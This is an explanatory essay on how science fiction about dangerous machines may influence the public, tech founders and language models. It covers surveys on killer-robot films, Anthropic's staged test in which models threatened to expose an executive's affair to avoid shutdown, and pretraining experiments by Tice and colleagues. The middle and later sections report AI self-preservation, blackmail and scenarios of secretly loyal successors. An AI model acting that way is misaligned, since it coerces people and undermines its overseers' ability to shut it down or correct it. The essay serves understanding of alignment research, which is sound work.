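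Founders of technology companies also show signs of having read these stories. Elon Musk named two of the floating platforms on which SpaceX lands its rockets after ships in Banks's Culture novels. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, titled a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" and wrote in it that the takeoff had started. The title resembles Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", which may be a tribute or a coincidence. Musk evidently enjoyed Banks, though he presumably hasn't adopted all of the Culture's ideas, since it has no money and he runs several companies. Altman uses the vocabulary of Vinge's successors. But we can't tell from these names which of their decisions the books changed.

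These stories have left a more definite trace in the tests that AI researchers write. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage from *AI 2027* in which a misaligned AI has to design its successor and wants the successor to share its goals. The researchers gave such texts to Claude Opus 4.5, which turned this one into a test question. In it, a model has to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

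### What the public fears

Most research on the public deals with AI in general or with armed robots, and very little of it isolates stories about a singularity. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People live much longer, but may lose their identity.
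- Nobody has to work, but people may become redundant.
- Machines satisfy our desires, but people may stop needing one another.
- Machines give us power over others, but may turn against us.

Cave and Dihal think that much depends on control in each pair of hopes and fears. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" bring about the second fear by fulfilling the second hope too thoroughly. But Cave and Dihal surveyed works, so their categories describe what writers imagined and don't show what readers came to believe.

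Cave and Coughlan, in *Scary Robots*, presented eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four gloomy, to a nationally representative sample of the British public and asked them what AI is. Only 42 per cent gave a plausible definition, and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. The best-known narratives concerned automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. Many respondents had evidently come across an idea close to the subject of singularity stories, though not necessarily in fiction. Newspapers also often illustrate articles about AI with pictures of robots.

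More recent polling points to an ordinary worry about jobs. In a King's College London survey reported by Euronews (2026), four in ten people said that AI has more disadvantages than advantages. Bobby Duffy, one of the survey's authors, said the public was watching AI with more fear than excitement and was particularly concerned about entry-level jobs. This fear is similar to that of Underhill and his salesmen, but someone looking for a first job can have it without reading Williamson.

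*From tools to thieves* (2025) asked more than 12,000 Americans for their own metaphors for AI, because offering a list of gloomy narratives might have put ideas into their heads. Respondents who thought of Skynet could say so without prompting. The two metaphors in the title, at least, do not come from science fiction.

### Films and killer robots

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing cause and effect with an experiment about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They summarised the experiment for Good Authority in reply to a claim in a newspaper article that stories about killer robots distort our decisions.

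Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Respondents said which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, several of them about killer robots. Half did this before answering questions about autonomous weapons and half did it afterwards, so only the first half had just been reminded of the films when they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

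Neither the label nor the reminder of the films made a significant difference. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. They were even more opposed if the film questions came first, but Young and Carpenter found this only among the most devoted viewers. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that the label didn't change public opinion, although it seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign for a ban.

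The researchers chose the order of the questions, so they could measure the effect of a reminder fairly well. They couldn't choose who watched the films, though, and people who already distrust armed machines may simply enjoy films in which such machines are the villains. Other surveys have linked watching science fiction to greater support for technologies such as gene editing, so it isn't always associated with fear.

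It is harder to know what people would think if the films didn't exist. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence institute, quotes Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons and is struck by how much the *Terminator* films influence the debate. He wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all if science fiction hadn't prepared them to. Young and Carpenter's experiment can't be used to settle this. If the films have made everyone slightly more fearful, comparing the two halves of the sample won't reveal it, because both will be affected. Researchers would need a group of people who had never heard of killer robots, which would now be hard to recruit.

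Campaigners are easier to study because there are fewer of them. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading advocates of a ban and observed them at campaign events, because scholars had often asserted a link between fiction and policy but rarely looked for evidence of one. The Royal Society published the findings of four workshops on the limitations of common stories about AI, held in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. Its report documents that experts worry about the effects of these stories, but the effects themselves are much harder to establish.

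### The machine that found out about Kyle

AI systems are trained on more of this fiction than any person could read. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, much of it from the internet. Skynet and HAL appear in this text. In *post-training*, developers use examples and rewards to turn the model into a helpful and well-behaved assistant.

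The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic published in 2025. An AI model has access to the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, which reveals that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in up to 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic tried such scenarios on sixteen models from several developers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle as often as Claude did. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

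Anthropic's staff set up the test by giving the model a goal, a threat to that goal and a secret to use, so the rates don't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary work. The company says it has never seen that happen. One member of its alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (reposted in Willison, 2026). The test is therefore a kind of scenario fiction in which the model is the main character.

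### Anthropic's explanation

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, set out what the company thought had gone wrong. Their explanation has three parts:

1. The safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it gave them little guidance on what to do when they could act by themselves, for example by sending email.
2. Without that guidance, the model took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave.
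3. It "most likely" learned what to expect from science fiction.

The company put the last part more bluntly on the social network X, where it traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Leistner, *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*). In the next sentence, it conceded that its own post-training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*), but few headlines mentioned this.

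The evidence for a gap in the safety training is fairly good. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, describes repeating that training on a small scale with a smaller model. The bad behaviour decreased slightly and then levelled off. If the training had been accidentally rewarding blackmail, the behaviour should have increased.

The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 was acting out a story comes from a test about sabotaging cancer research. Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in the scenario randomly chosen names, and the model behaved much worse under those names than as Claude. It seems to have learned good behaviour partly as a trait of Claude, and to have dropped it more readily when playing someone else. It still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

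The evidence for the role of science fiction is only indirect. Kutasov and colleagues added stories about good machines to the training text, rather than removing the evil ones to see whether the blackmail stopped. They had a model write the stories, which were about superintelligent AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document where Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. The first batch contained 14 million tokens, or pieces of words, roughly the length of a hundred novels. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on them made a model noticeably less likely to misbehave in the staged tests. Training on a larger collection, which combined stories with other documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

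Some of the stories don't sound much like science fiction. In about 12,000 of them, the AI sets healthy boundaries, manages its self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while a narrator describes its inner life. Adding these to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which element matters, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

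Stories can evidently change how a model behaves, but that doesn't establish where the blackmail came from, since stories could correct behaviour they didn't cause. Other remedies also worked, and the best of them contained no stories about AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across three staged tests. Training it on examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent, but adding the AI's ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3 per cent.

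The most efficient training consisted of conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval, because attacks happen faster than staff can respond. Three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

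Since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, no Claude model has blackmailed anyone in the test. This is somewhat weaker evidence of good behaviour because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on very similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had broader training. Newer models may also have read about Kyle. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario. Good behaviour towards Kyle also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, since a Claude model with the improved training was among those that broke into real organisations in 2026.

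### Bringing up a model on different books

Tice and colleagues came much closer to testing Anthropic's explanation. They pretrained four small language models that differed mainly in how much text about AI they were trained on, then asked each one thousands of questions. Every question described a situation, often one where the AI could deceive people or avoid a shutdown, and offered one good action and one bad one.

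The researchers trained one model on ordinary internet text. For another, they filtered out most writing about AI, along with unfriendly references to other non-human intelligent beings, which removed about 9 per cent of the text. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, with AIs making bad choices in one model's documents and good choices in the other's. The documents included research papers, news articles, film plots and science-fiction passages. The researchers wrote them to match one set of questions and kept back a second set that the documents didn't cover.

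The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action.

| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Questions they didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs that choose badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs that choose well | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on filtered text did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so what people write about AI seems to affect how a model behaves. This is the best support so far for Anthropic's suspicion. But the filter removed safety research and journalism as well as novels, so the comparison doesn't show that fiction was responsible.

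The extra documents about bad AIs had surprisingly little effect. They raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on the questions they covered and made no difference on the others. Even after training on millions of such documents, the model chose the bad option about half the time, as it would if it picked between the two options at random.

Adding documents about good AIs had a far larger effect than filtering out documents about bad ones, and the effect carried over to questions the added documents didn't cover. In many of the added documents, the AI considers the bad action before deciding against it. The filtered model's training data had hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice, which may be why filtering helped less.

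All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about good AIs. The model trained on text about bad AIs also chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. Other training schedules did produce a lasting increase in bad choices, so the result isn't a general rule.

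These models are far smaller than commercial ones and could only answer questions, not carry out a plan. The researchers could afford to pretrain each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to luck, though the largest probably are not. People have already begun to put the idea into practice. A group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs for some of the experiments, and it is probably one of the first publishers of fiction intended for AI systems.

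### Is it the novelists' fault?

Futurism's *Blame Game* accuses Anthropic of blaming the internet, and so humanity at large, for its own product's behaviour. It also suspects the industry of advertising threats to sell the solutions. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* notes that the company had recently agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who said it had used their works without permission. Anthropic should probably be careful about criticising the contents of those works.

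It is fair to blame Anthropic, because it chose the text, built the model and left the gap in its safety training. But these complaints don't show that the explanation is false.

There are better reasons to doubt that science fiction is the main cause. One is that the test's plot, blackmail over an affair, is typical of stories about people. Skynet launches missiles and HAL kills astronauts, but neither threatens to reveal an affair. A model trained without any stories about robots could still predict that a desperate person who discovers a secret would probably use it for blackmail.

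The reasoning also doesn't require a villain. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model has the goal of serving American interests. Its reasoning starts from the fact that it can't do this after being shut down, and goes on to the affair. Good made much the same point in 1970, when he imagined a machine looking after its own power supply. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's original summary of the tests, which attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning". The two explanations are compatible, because a model has to work out which actions would be clever in order to predict what a clever character will do next.

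The Next Web calls the fiction explanation plausible but doubts that it is complete. Researchers could test it more directly by pretraining two models on the same text, with only the fiction about AI removed for one, and then giving both the email account at Summit Bridge. The experiment would be expensive because both models would need to handle long tasks. Even the small models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of chip time each.

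Current evidence gives novelists little reason to stop writing about dangerous machines. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's remedy is to add more stories, and Tice and colleagues also had much more success adding good examples than removing writing about AI. Gwern had already warned in the 2022 MoogleBook story that a model might imitate the fiction it reads. Developers who filtered out every story about dangerous machines would lose that warning too.
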